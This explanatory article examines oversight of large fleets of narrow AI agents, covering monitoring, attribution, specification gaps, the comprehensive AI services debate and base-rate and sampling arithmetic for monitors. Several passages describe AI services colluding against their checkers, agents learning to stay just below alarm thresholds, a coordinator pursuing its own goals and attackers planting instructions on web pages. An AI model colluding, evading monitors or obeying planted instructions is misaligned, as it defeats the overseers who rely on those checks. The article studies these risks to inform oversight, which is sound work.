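# Overseeing vast fleets of narrow AI agents: monitoring, attribution and value specification at scale

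## What is a fleet of narrow agents, and what does overseeing it involve?

An AI agent is a software system that plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and adjusts to the results. A narrow agent does only one kind of task, such as sorting insurance claims or booking flights. A fleet is a large population of agents that can affect one another, whether they have one owner or thousands. Companies already run millions of such agents, and some researchers expect very capable AI to consist of many narrow systems instead of a single general one, or recommend building it that way. Safety would then depend on people's ability to notice when agents go wrong, trace harm to its source and specify what each agent should do. It is not obvious that they could do this for billions of agents.

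### What makes an agent narrow

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a current agent, in a report prepared for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The agent combines a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, with software called a "harness" that runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan, the harness turns the next step into an action such as a search or a file edit, and the outcome goes back to the model as new text. The model revises the plan, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop, so it is not an agent in this sense. "Plan" here means text that would count as planning if a person had written it, and the word implies nothing about what goes on inside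 the model.

Loops like this are older than language models. Chess engines and self-driving cars have them too, and those systems are narrow in a strong sense, since a chess engine can only play chess. Most narrow agents of 2026 are narrow in a weaker sense. The model inside a claims agent could also write a sonnet or debug a program, but the company confines it to claims by instructing it to follow a standard procedure, giving it access to the claims records and little else, and adding filters that block answers the company's documents don't support. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the clothing company Levi Strauss is bringing more than 1,000 domain-specific agents onto one platform, using models from two suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

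An agent is only as narrow as the limits placed on it, so one with careless permissions may be able to do far more than its job requires. Agents with different jobs can also share a weakness. A correlated failure occurs when many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a prompt (the text instructions a model receives) or some other component. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in an agent's specification recurs in every copy that runs from it, whereas a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent problem.

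### General capability from narrow parts

The idea of getting general intelligence from narrow parts predates today's agents. Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single mind with its own goals, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. These services are an expanding range of systems that each perform a bounded task and together cover nearly everything people want done, including developing further services. Complex services combine specialised ones, and some services only coordinate others. His main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and optimising it for quality and efficiency does not reward computation spent on anything else. A system can therefore have broad knowledge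 and a narrow task. Agents are only one class of product among several in this model. Drexler also separates a system's development from its use, so developers can test a stable product at length before releasing it. People disagree about whether this approach would make AI easier to control than a single general agent.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Drexler as a precedent but treats the same structure mainly as a source of risk. It uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper gives the example of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, which coordinates the work, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings.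 Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends, and Agent A writes up the result. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. A patchwork AGI would be a group that could combine its members' skills in this way across enough kinds of task to count as AGI.

The argument for expecting the patches to combine is mostly about price. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a lot. They also argue that single models have uneven abilities, and say most can't complete three-hour software tasks. Single models have improved quickly since then, so this part of the argument is now weaker. How fast the patches combine depends on how much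 it costs to connect agents. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will stay sparse, but common communication protocols could quickly make it dense.

The paper's main concern is a patchwork of agents that nobody designed. Drexler's developers deliberately build and test each service, but a network that grows by itself has no developer and may have no clear moment of arrival. The paper suggests looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. It also proposes four layers of safeguards, beginning with the design of the markets in which agents trade. It is fairly pessimistic about accountability, citing the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which very many contributed. It also concedes that centralised oversight may not be possible.

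### One travel booking, three tasks

Reid and colleagues describe a failure that begins when a contractor asks a company's general-purpose chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney the following week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a second agent that makes the bookings. This is delegation, in which one agent hands another a task along with some of its authority, here the authority to spend the company's money. The chatbot's message is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of fare, because the contractor mentioned neither. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That is usually true, but here it leads the agent to buy a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

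Monitoring means watching agents while they act, so as to detect and stop failures. It is hard here because neither step looks wrong by itself. The chatbot passed on a faithful summary, and the booking agent bought the sort of ticket it often buys. A rule that held every business-class fare for human approval would have stopped this purchase, but it would also have interrupted every executive's trip and let through an economy ticket from the wrong airport. The value of such a rule depends partly on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. If nearly every booking is fine, a reviewer will mostly be approving good ones. The company could instead audit the bookings by checking a selection of them against its travel policy, usually after the fact. That takes less work and might well reveal the pattern, though too late to help this contractor.

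Attribution means establishing which agents, and which principals behind them, caused an outcome. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the company and, for this one trip, the contractor. In the case of the bad ticket, the contractor left out the airport, the chatbot did not ask for it, the booking agent guessed, and whoever connected the two agents allowed them to exchange free text. Each of these was necessary for the mistake, so singling out one is partly a matter of judgement. An investigator needs at least a trace, the linked record of one task as it passes through several services or agents. Even a complete record of messages would not be enough, because the message between the agents does not contain the false belief about an executive from head office. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message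 as well as the message itself.

Value specification means stating what agents should and should not bring about, in a form that governs their behaviour. The instruction "Book travel for staff" leaves open whether the booking agent may guess missing details. The Gradient Institute's framework uses the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it while running. For the booking example, Reid and colleagues propose a form in which the chatbot has to submit the departure airport and cabin class. If the booking agent finds these fields empty, it stops and asks. This works because it turns "do not guess" into a condition that ordinary software can check. However, it covers only the gaps that somebody foresaw, and the form has no field for whether the contractor would rather take the train.

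A fleet's oversight burden is the human work, computing and money needed to keep its failures below an accepted level. One booking might take a minute of somebody's attention. But the same booking agent serves the whole company, and it will make the same guess for other contractors who forget to name an airport. Because the guess is the same each time, one repair to the form corrects all of those bookings.

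### Who has authority over the agents

The company in this example could repair the form because it ran both agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the singular setting, one organisation runs every agent and can rewrite any instruction, read any log and shut down any agent. Besides the travel booking, examples include coding agents inside a software team and the systems that ServiceNow, a business software company, sells for coordinating specialised agents across a firm's departments.

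In the federated setting, agents from several organisations work under shared rules, which may come from a contract or a marketplace operator. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Working across firms creates new kinds of error. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share one order record for coffee, with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's side means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's side reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The form that fixed the travel booking does not help here, because every field is already filled in. Attribution is also harder, because each firm's logs stop at its own boundary and an investigator cannot join them unless the firms have arranged for it beforehand.

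In the open setting, agents interact under no common authority. An agent's owner may not know who is behind the other party, or even whether it is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile. An organisation that operates there can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or give the agent wide scope and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The first option is one reason agents that deal with the public tend to be narrow.

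A company can also end up in the open setting without choosing it. It may build a customer-service agent for human customers, and then a customer it cannot identify sends their own agent to argue about a refund.

After consulting online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, Reid and colleagues concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". As of mid-2026, organisations had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, because some of them start several worker agents on parts of one job. Some customer-facing systems also passed a query from one agent to another, but typically in a single hand-off with the full context attached, and often with only one agent active at a time. The evidence is fairly thin. The paper's acknowledgements thank ten people for consultation on industry practice, and the market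 was changing fast. The finding also covers only deliberate coordination. Agents that work for different employees already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so one agent's mistake can reach another.

### How many agents there are

Nobody has a census of agents. The largest published count comes from Agent 365, a service Microsoft launched in May 2026 for companies to register their agents, including those from other vendors' platforms. In July Microsoft reported nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies. On 17 November Microsoft (2026) reported more than 50 million, and said such numbers raise the question of who owns each agent and what risk it carries.

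A registered agent may not be doing anything. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the July figures, asked how many of the 40 million perform useful work. It is also unclear what counts as one agent, since a single design can run as many copies, each with its own task and context. Other agents are never registered, and Microsoft now offers tools for finding those that run unnoticed on employees' computers. The 50 million is best read as the size of one company's register, and the number of agents at work in the world could be lower or higher.

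*Agent Adoption* (2025), a much-cited projection by the market research firm IDC, forecasts more than 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million agents in 2025. If growth is steady, the number would multiply by roughly 2.5 each year, reaching around 63 million in 2026. Microsoft's register is of the same order of magnitude, although it counts registered rather than active agents.

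IDC also expects these agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day, or about 2.5 million every second. This number may matter more for oversight than the number of agents, since a monitor has to check what agents do. But it is a projection by a market forecaster writing for technology vendors, who stand to gain from a boom, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. IDC expects the agents to consume 3.7 trillion tokens or calls a day, or about 17 per action. A token is a fragment of a word, and one step by a language-model agent commonly takes hundreds or thousands of them. Either the unit means something else or one of the figures is far off, so the forecast is a guide to the order of magnitude at most.

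## Are many narrow agents easier to oversee than one general agent?

Much of the debate on this question concerns Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Drexler and his critics agree that messages between services are easier to see and control than what happens inside them. They disagree about how large the services will be. If useful work splits into small tasks, most of what matters will pass between services, where people can inspect it. Otherwise, a few large systems will do most of the work internally, out of sight.

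### What narrow services offer an overseer

In his summary of Drexler, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as having limits on the results it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. These limits are meant to answer an old worry that almost any open-ended goal gives an advanced AI system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals reaching far into the future. Acquiring a data centre would not help a system translate a sentence. He adds that developers can penalise side effects and the use of computing power during training, so that optimising a system harder makes it narrower, much as a car designed for racing has no room for a load of passengers.

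A bounded task can still have a dangerous answer. Wei Dai, a critic commenting on the summary, asked why a planning service told to cure cancer would not return a plan that involved human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would then lie in the plan, where it should be easier to find than in the service's own aims, though he admitted he could not really say why. His answer also depends on somebody reading the plan, and Dai was imagining a hurried developer who had removed the human-readable version.

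Drexler's controls apply to what goes into and out of a system, since he does not expect people to understand the inside of a neural network. A component cannot pass on information it never received, however cleverly it encodes its messages, so limiting what goes in also limits what can leak out. Developers can also provide a skill as a separate service. A system trained with a good external tool has little need to develop its own version, and a monitor can see each call to the tool. The pattern of calls gives a rough idea of what the system is working on. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to one for synthesising neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

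This kind of monitoring is much better at detecting unusual kinds of task than at detecting a routine task that goes wrong. For example, the travel agent that bought a business-class ticket from the wrong airport used the same services it uses for every booking.

Services might also cooperate against the people checking them. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier:

- there are few actors
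- the scheme still works if some of them defect
- the actors have similar histories and objectives
- they deal with each other repeatedly and can all see what the others do
- they all know that these conditions hold

Reversing the conditions makes collusion fragile, and he thinks developers would often reverse them anyway. They would ask several different systems for competing proposals, use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and add varied critics, any one of which could expose a bad answer. Adding untrusted systems could then make the whole more trustworthy, which is one of the few ways a larger number helps the overseer.

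His argument is about systems that answer questions inside an arrangement somebody designed. Agents trading in a market, by contrast, deal with each other repeatedly and can watch each other's prices. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by responding to market signals, without communicating. An overseer could not have detected this by inspecting messages between the algorithms.

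Tomašev and colleagues still think that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. The safety of a single system depends on aligning an opaque thought process, while the safety of a multi-agent system depends partly on regulating interactions that outsiders can observe and an operator can slow down. For example, the operator could forbid an agent that runs code from directly calling an agent that holds data, and route every such request through a monitored gateway. The claim applies to markets built with these controls. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that interactions could become too numerous for people to verify, and that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold.

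### The coordinator

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts much of this. He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system is superhuman in all areas, and he guesses that a superintelligence made of services would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one. But he thinks the approach faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

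Ngo expects trouble when the services are combined. Someone or something has to take a new task, choose the services, divide up the work and judge the results. He thinks doing this for arbitrary tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning, and training over long enough periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. The coordinator would therefore lack the limits that make a translator safe, and if it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them.

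Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too. Drexler's report works through one example, in engineering design. One part talks to the client, another turns the client's informal wishes into a technical specification, and a third generates candidate designs and tests them in simulation. None of the parts is tasked with optimising the state of the world. The example is fairly convincing for engineering, where a specification can define when the work is finished, but running a company has no such end point. Ngo suggests that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has little reason to keep the executive, and the narrow systems may merge into one with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

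In a 2022 post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he expects dividing AI into services will either miss "the heart of intelligence", leaving the services irrelevant, or put so much general ability into one of them that it contains the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting a very capable system to pursue what its designers intend. Soares was answering an "imaginary Eric", warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one, and said he was not giving full arguments, so the post gives readers who don't share his expectations about intelligence little reason to adopt them. If he is right, though, inspecting a million narrow agents would provide little assurance unless overseers also understood the agent directing them.

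Dai's main objection is that protective services may arrive late, when simpler, lower-level services are already in wide use and hard to restrict. For example, forecasting how disruptive a new technology will be would reduce risk, but there are few past cases to train a forecasting service on, and they may not resemble the next one. He thinks such forecasting would take something close to a general reasoner, and by then AI would already have produced many risky technologies. Shah replied that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it. Monitoring could have the same problem, because judging whether an unfamiliar action is harmful may take more general ability than performing it.

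Harm can also arise between services that all work as specified, without a powerful coordinator. Drexler acknowledges that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and calls for more study of how to avoid it. Tomašev and colleagues give a more mundane example: many agents save text to a shared database that other agents search. Each summary may be accurate and within its agent's instructions, but a large volume of near-duplicates makes every search slower and less accurate. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, and monitoring the interface would show only permitted entries. They suggest charging a fee that rises with the redundancy of each entry, which could work where somebody runs the database and can measure redundancy.

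### How far useful work divides

Ngo and Shah debated these points and agreed that the crux is how far useful work can be broken into bounded tasks without losing to a system that does the whole job.

Ngo uses his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, which he kept revising as he went. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to another service that wrote essays. He doesn't object to an AI having modules, but he expects systems to be uncompetitive if people must specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even understand them. End-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole process from input to output, was already beating systems with hand-designed stages. Shah shared Ngo's doubt and expected structured services to come first, then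 lose to a single agent at most tasks.

Drexler thinks the divisions are in the work itself. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations share little information from day to day, so a single system that handled all three would reproduce the divisions internally and hide them. He cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few specialist networks out of thousands. The specialisms emerged in training rather than being assigned. The example shows that specialisation can be useful, but it also supports Ngo, because the specialisms covered what Drexler calls "peculiar" aspects of grammar and meaning, and no manager would have divided the work that way.

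Hanson compares AI services to firms. A company tends to make what needs close coordination with its main decisions and buy what an ordinary contract can specify. Marx expected a few giant firms to absorb everything, and most scholars now think he was wrong. Hanson thinks newcomers to programming make a similar mistake when they overestimate how easy it is to build large software without internal structure. By this analogy, the size of services will vary from task to task.

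Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, and it favours each side on different points. Plenty of commercial work consists of bounded tasks, judging by Levi Strauss's 1,000 domain-specific agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that developers often build software around a model to make it follow the usual steps of one field, which makes the model perform somewhat worse in others. That fits Drexler's account of routine work.

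A harder test is whether narrow agents can be combined to do complex work. Reid and colleagues found few deliberate hand-offs, and these usually carried the full context. That may be because the task did not split cleanly, or just because passing on everything is easier to build. Coding tools that start several worker agents look more like Ngo's coordinator than Drexler's design team, because a general model typically divides the work during the job, instead of engineers dividing it in advance.

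Drexler's view has held up better on interfaces. Agents mostly communicate in ordinary language, increasingly through shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. So far, learned codes that people cannot follow have not replaced readable messages between agents. But readable messages can still leave out important information, as they did in the travel booking.

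More work is also staying inside single agents. The strongest models are well past the three-hour limit that Tomašev and colleagues reported for software tasks, and by late 2026 they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An overseer can still see which files such an agent edits and which tools it calls, but can't check its reasoning at a hand-off to a second agent, because there isn't one. On present evidence, routine work divides well among narrow agents, but long, complicated work is moving towards the larger services that Drexler's critics expected.

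### Many services, few models

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Many readers came away expecting developers to train a separate system for each task. By 2023 it was clear that developers were instead training a few foundation models, large models that learn from very broad data, and adapting each one to many jobs.

The reason is mostly cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a narrow system costs $20 million to train from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each job it is adapted to. Separate systems are cheaper for up to 52 jobs, but for 1,000 jobs they cost $20 billion and the shared model costs $2 billion. Small specialised models are still worth running, but they are now often derived from a large general one.

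This weakens one of the main arguments for narrow services. Drexler argued that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", as a translation system lacks the ability to steer a vehicle. That is no longer true of most narrow agents, because they run on general models. His point about information still holds for facts that the agent never receives, so an agent without access to the payroll can't reveal anyone's salary. For general skills and public knowledge, instructions and permissions now have to set the limits that missing abilities would have set, and they can fail suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues describe attackers planting instructions on a web page for an agent to read and obey. If the attack works, the attacker can use any of the model's abilities that the agent's permissions allow.

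Shared models also make checks less independent. A proposer and a critic built on the same model may miss the same errors, and similarity was one of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Tomašev and colleagues mention that copies of one model may coordinate better than people do, which helps them get work done but is a concern if they are supposed to check each other. Developers can vary the training, instructions or supplier, but agents that look different may still fail together, and how often they do is a statistical question.

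A defender of the services model can reply that a general model may still play a narrow role, and that a role with clear inputs, outputs and permissions is most of what an overseer needs. Concentration also makes oversight more practical. Inspectors have fewer companies to examine because only a few can afford to train a leading model, and one repair to a base model can improve every service built on it once developers adopt the new version.

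### What each side expects oversight to cost

These positions imply different things about where the oversight burden will fall. Few were presented as forecasts, so the expectations in the table are inferred from each position.

| View | Where most human work should go | Where serious failures should begin |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services (Drexler) | Designing and testing each kind of service, with occasional questions from services in use | In poorly bounded services, with warning signs in their calls to other services |
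| Powerful coordinators (Ngo, Soares) | Understanding the few most general systems | In those systems, while the narrow agents under them behave normally |
| Late safeguards (Dai) | Covering for monitors that are not yet good enough | In new activities that no monitor can judge |
| Harm from interaction | Studying how agents affect one another | Between agents that each pass their own tests |
| Shared foundation models | Checking a few base models and their updates | In many services at about the same time |

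Drexler is the most optimistic about how much human effort oversight will take. He expects corrections from all users to improve a widely used service, so that each user has less correcting to do. He also expects services to predict when people would be concerned about an action, and to ask for advice when they are unsure whether people would approve. If that works, human effort should grow with the number of kinds of service, and much more slowly with the number of copies. A company running 10,000 copies of one booking agent would not need many more overseers than a company running 100.

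Others expect the drawback of narrow agents to be delay. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, on breaking the task of curing cancer into narrower goals and checking that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or months compared with using a single agent. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to switch to a single agent, but the cancer example was close enough to unsettle him.

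Drexler's argument that human oversight need not slow progress applies to basic AI research, where people can set objectives and watch for danger from outside the process. He says many applications that act directly on the world, by contrast, will need extensive human involvement during development. These applications include commercial agents that book travel, settle claims or negotiate with suppliers. If checking them takes as much time as McCluskey feared, companies under competitive pressure will probably start removing approval steps even while their agents remain narrow.

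## How does the amount of checking grow with the number of agents?

If an overseer checks every action, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the overseer checks every pair of agents that could affect each other, it grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If the overseer checks every possible group, it doubles with each extra agent.

A convenient worked example is IDC's forecast that a billion agents will take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, or 217 actions per agent. The forecast is rough, though Perilli (2026) was still presenting the same figures for IDC in April, in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*. If the forecast is ten times too high, the daily totals can be divided by ten and the ratios stay the same.

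### Pairs and groups

In a fleet of n agents, each agent could interact with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, a thousand make 499,500, and a billion make about 500 quadrillion. The number of possible groups grows even faster. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^n possible groups, counting the empty group and each agent alone. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and 300 agents can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe.

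An overseer can't ignore combinations of agents, because harm can begin between agents that each pass their own tests. Nobody could test every combination, but fortunately most agents never interact. The best measurements come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) mapped who had commented on or replied to whom about five days after the launch. They found 209,504 one-way links among 22,021 agents, or about 1 in 2,300 of the 485 million possible links.

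The share of possible links falls automatically as a network grows, so the number of links per agent is a better guide. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reported a share 25 times as high as in Li and colleagues' network, but only about four links per agent, which together imply a sample of around 380 agents. Li and colleagues' network had 9.5 links per agent. At that rate, a billion agents would have about 10 billion links out of a possible quintillion, and doubling the fleet would only double the links.

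The gap between the possible and observed numbers is even larger for groups. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counted 49,519 groups, averaging ten members each, among 23,840 Moltbook agents, or about two groups per agent. The number of possible groups has more than 7,000 digits. The observed count overstates how much agents interacted in groups, since many members had commented on the same popular post without interacting with each other.

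Agents that chat on a website may not be typical, and business agents could have more partners. Bad messages can also spread quickly through a sparse network. In Li and colleagues' data, the most connected agent had 16,879 links, and agents were an average of 2.39 steps apart. An overseer can save effort by watching such hubs closely, but a bad message that gets past a hub could reach much of the network in two or three steps.

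### The base-rate problem

Checking every action once is already a lot of work. Suppose 1 action in 10 million is harmful, and an automated monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. These assumptions describe a fairly safe fleet and a good monitor.

The example fleet takes about 21,700 harmful actions a day. The monitor catches all but 217 of them, but it also raises 217 million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The general formula is

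share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is its false alarm rate.

A person who clears one alarm a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. The table applies this pace to fleets of different sizes.

| Agents | Actions a day | Possible pairs | Harmful actions | False alarms a day | Reviewers on duty |
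|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 217,000 | 499,500 | 1 every 46 days | 217 | about half of one |
| 1 million | 217 million | 500 billion | 22 a day | 217,000 | 452 |
| 1 billion | 217 billion | 500 quadrillion | 21,700 a day | 217 million | 452,000 |

The largest fleet needs about 633,000 reviewers if each works five days a week, or 3.2 million if each alarm takes five minutes to review. One reviewer on duty covers about 2,200 agents at any fleet size, so the burden per agent does not rise as the fleet grows. If we also assume that each of the 633,000 reviewers costs $40,000 a year, review would cost about $25 billion a year. IDC expects the tokens for all these actions to cost more than $68 billion a year, so review would add over a third to that, which is a plausible expense even though many companies would resist it.

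Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder. Each would see a real alarm about once every 21 working days, after dismissing some 10,000 false ones. Sending them more alarms may reduce safety, since *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds in a model of tired reviewers that safety peaks well before every action goes to a human.

The base-rate argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 contains traces of a break-in. Even if a detector misses nothing, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means that only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the same detector would need a false alarm rate of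 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that designers could achieve that rate while still catching most attacks. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one.

Axelsson's figures for break-ins were also guesses, as he acknowledged, but his main result doesn't depend on them much. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the agent example, raising detection from 99% to 100% finds 217 more harmful actions a day and barely changes the reviewers' workload. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Around 90 reviewers could then handle the whole fleet.

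This also makes published test scores hard to use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real use does. If half of the test cases are harmful, 99.9% of the alarms from the monitor in this example are correct, compared with 0.01% in the fleet.

### What a random sample can show

An auditor could check a random sample of actions instead of investigating every alarm. Suppose the auditor checks m actions and all are harmless. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^m, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/m. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety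 signals*. For example, if none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500.

To show that fewer than 1 action in 10 million is harmful, an auditor needs to check 30 million actions and find none that are harmful. At one check a minute, 250 people would need a year to do this. The number of checks is the same whether the fleet has a million agents or a billion, so sampling appears to solve the scaling problem.

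This works only if people accept a limit on the rate of harmful actions rather than on their number. A billion-agent fleet that meets this limit could still take nearly 21,700 harmful actions a day. If the public will accept no more than one a day, the auditor has to show a rate below 1 in 217 billion. That takes 651 billion checks without finding a harmful action, equivalent to checking every action for three days. A fleet ten times as large would need ten times as many checks. The auditor also has to recognise a failure on sight, which can be hard because a ticket from the wrong airport, for example, looks much like any other ticket.

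Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why a few tests are not enough. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

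Angell and colleagues then altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's internals. It also estimates the rate for only one request, and even innocent rewording sometimes changed that rate by several orders of magnitude.

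*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred requests was to produce a bad answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. It used this pattern to forecast the risk across 90,000 requests from 900, and 86% of its forecasts for misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test set, and it relies on the ten riskiest test requests, so an unlucky test set can skew the forecast. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good enough to decide whether a product needs more work before release, but it is much less useful for promising that a bad answer will never occur.

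Sampling is least useful against a single catastrophic act. The chance of catching one particular action equals the share of actions that the auditor checks. In the example, thirty million checks cover 0.014% of one day's actions, so the auditor would almost certainly miss it. To have a 95% chance of catching it in time, the auditor has to check 95% of all actions before they take effect. Sampling works better against repeated misconduct. If an agent misbehaves 300 times, an auditor who checks 1% of its actions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

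The obvious response is to check the actions with the highest stakes instead of a random sample. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 steps in which customers' agents used a tool. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of the steps, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. If the example fleet had the same mix, about 1.7 billion of its daily actions would be irreversible. Running the monitor only on those would cut false alarms to 1.7 million a day and the reviewers on duty to about 3,600.

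That is a big saving, but the mix of steps may change. Nearly half came from software engineering, where people can usually undo mistakes, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to grow. Its own model, Claude, sorted the steps one at a time. This kind of triage would let through a series of steps that each look reversible but could together do serious damage.

### When copies fail together

The sampling arithmetic so far assumes that failures are independent. Agents that share a model or a prompt break this assumption, and the correction can be drastic. If any two checks have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always give the same result), then m checks carry about as much information as

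m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. Education researchers use the same correction because students in one class tend to resemble each other. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, classes of 20 with a correlation of 0.05 nearly double the number of students that a trial needs.

The loss is much greater with larger numbers. A million checks with a correlation of only 0.01 are worth about 100 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the checks find no failures, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of very roughly 3 in 100 instead of 3 in a million, although the exact limit depends on how the failures cluster. For example, if every copy of a booking agent receives a faulty update on Tuesday night,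 a million clean bookings from Tuesday afternoon are very weak evidence about Wednesday's bookings.

An auditor learns more by spreading the checks across unrelated designs. If the fleet has 1,000 such designs and the auditor makes 1,000 checks on each, the same million checks are as informative as about 91,000 independent ones. But unrelated designs are hard to find when most agents are built on a few foundation models.

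There is some evidence that models make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten agents bet on the answers to questions. Agents running the same model had errors with an average correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent alone. Using models from several suppliers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82.

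These numbers are for forecasting errors, so they should not be used in the formula as rates of shared misconduct. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that the result depends on how independence is defined. Two unrelated models will both fail on hard questions and pass easy ones, so they will agree more often than their average scores would predict. This is a fair objection to blaming the agreement on the models' shared origins, but a monitor that fails on the same hard cases as the agent is a poor check whatever the reason.

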